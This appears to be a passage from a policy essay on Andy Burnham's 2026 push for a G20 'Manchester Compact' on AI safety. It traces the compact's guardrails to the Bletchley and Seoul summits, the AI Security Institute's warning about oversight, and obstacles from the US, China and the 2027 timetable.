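Burnham did not come to office with frontier risk in mind. In the summer Manthorpe reported that his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. On 22 September Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) described Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global agreement, with Britain as an honest broker. By 30 November he was telling MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He found it "unbelievable" how quickly the subject had grown in importance since he became prime minister in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

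Events played a large part in that change. A cyberattack had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline the week before. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Yet he chose to emphasise recursive self-improvement, a danger no cyberattack had demonstrated, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement.

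*Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety with four guardrails. All four have some precedent in the texts of the first two summits.

| Guardrail in 2026 | Closest precedent in 2023 or 2024 | What Burnham added |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | "Alignment with human intent" at Bletchley; evading human oversight at Seoul | Self-improving AI as the reason for urgency |
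| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Transparency from developers at Bletchley; monitoring of incidents at Seoul | A call for developers themselves to report quickly |
| Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks | Government testing at Bletchley; external evaluation at Seoul | New international standards from AISI, and its help for other countries |
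| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Benefits and misuse, both at Bletchley | Very little |

The announcement does not mention Bletchley, and similar wording had appeared elsewhere. Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20* reported that Narendra Modi had called at an earlier G20 summit for a "global compact on AI" built on effective human oversight, safety by design and transparency, with strict limits on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Modi's principles match Burnham's nearly as well as Bletchley's do. Calls for human control had become common, so the wording alone is not enough to tell where a British speechwriter found it.

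The people involved provide much better evidence of a link to Bletchley. Burnham was relying on a letter from AISI that he had asked it to publish, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). De Zoete and Burnikell signed it as the institute's directors, and Henry de Zoete had led Sunak's preparations for Bletchley. Over the preceding weekend Burnham had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI's origin to a 2023 meeting between Sunak and the same three men.

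AISI also supplied the argument. Its directors wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain about this. They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Extracts in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) show that the directors relied on recent figures from the companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, and Anthropic estimated that AI had led 26 per cent of its research and development. Nobody could have written that letter in 2023, but without an institute whose staff had spent three years studying frontier models, Burnham would have had to depend on the companies for the warning as well as the figures.

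This inheritance is mostly British and only partly international. The taskforce that became AISI existed before the Bletchley summit, and British governments of both parties funded it afterwards. If Britain had built the institute without ever holding a summit, it might have reached much the same position in November 2026, though recruiting staff and gaining access to models might have been harder.

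### What stands in the way of an agreement

The G20 has some advantages over the AI summits. It includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, so it is harder to criticize as a small club of rich countries. Its past, present and future chairs already plan together, as the Oxford memo proposed for the summit hosts. But it works by consensus, so one unwilling member can block a text.

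Burnham will take over the G20 chair from the United States, which has a different idea of what the group should say about AI. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September at Chapel Hill in North Carolina, opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. The United States endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that required nothing of it, and might do the same in Manchester. But incident reports and independent checks are useful only if developers cannot easily refuse them, so Burnham may have to choose between an American signature and binding guardrails.

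Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report from 4 December, calls the plan a diplomatic minefield and a possible "coalition of the willing". It lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. The leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long. AISI is to publish its proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, so other governments will soon have a more specific proposal to accept or reject.

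Britain's own conduct weakens its case for international agreement. Labour's 2024 manifesto, which Ritchie quotes, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Despite pressure from Parliament, Burnham now wants international agreement before he introduces a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting is defensible because most frontier developers are American and a British law might keep their models out of Britain. But Sunak also preferred expertise to legislation, and other governments may hesitate to accept duties that Britain has not imposed on itself. The government has at least put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils in its latest budget.

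Access to models is a more immediate problem. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* recounts that the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and that the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked Burnham about it in the Commons. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. If AISI is to check models on behalf of other countries, it will need access that does not depend on a developer's goodwill.

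### Two rival clubs

China and the United States have meanwhile been building groups of their own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. (Asia Times counts 28 partner nations, presumably because it leaves out China.) Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to develop their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap". Speakers at the July expert meeting were unimpressed, noting that no Western country and few African ones had joined. The organisation was described as more an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments.

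The American group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 and deals with supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany, Chile and the European Union, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement there in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Pax Silica's first project is a modest system for tracking and speeding up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. Many signatories also wanted Washington to reassure them that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

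China's club offers its members capacity, and the United States' club offers secure supplies and perhaps access. Neither exists to deal with dangerous models, so both resemble New Delhi's agenda more than Bletchley's. An action plan that China released in Shanghai does include security governance among its eight areas, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would prefer a framework centred on the UN, with safety as one of its main aims. But several participants in the expert meeting feared that the two groups together would divide AI governance into rival camps. That would make it harder to discuss a danger that both sides say they recognise.

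### Geneva in June 2027

The next AI summit takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026), the Swiss government set out the broad outlines in August 2026, before the September agreement on an incident channel and Burnham's proposal for a compact. As host, Switzerland has the same freedom over guests, programme and draft text that France and India had.

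Geneva's timing gives it an opportunity that earlier summits lacked. It falls a month after the second UN dialogue and five months before the G20 leaders meet in Manchester. By then, AISI's standards should have been public for six months, and governments outside the G20 will have had no formal part in discussing them. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suggests that Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically. If it moves forward, Geneva is the most obvious place to test wording on loss of control, provided the Swiss want a paragraph on it in their declaration.
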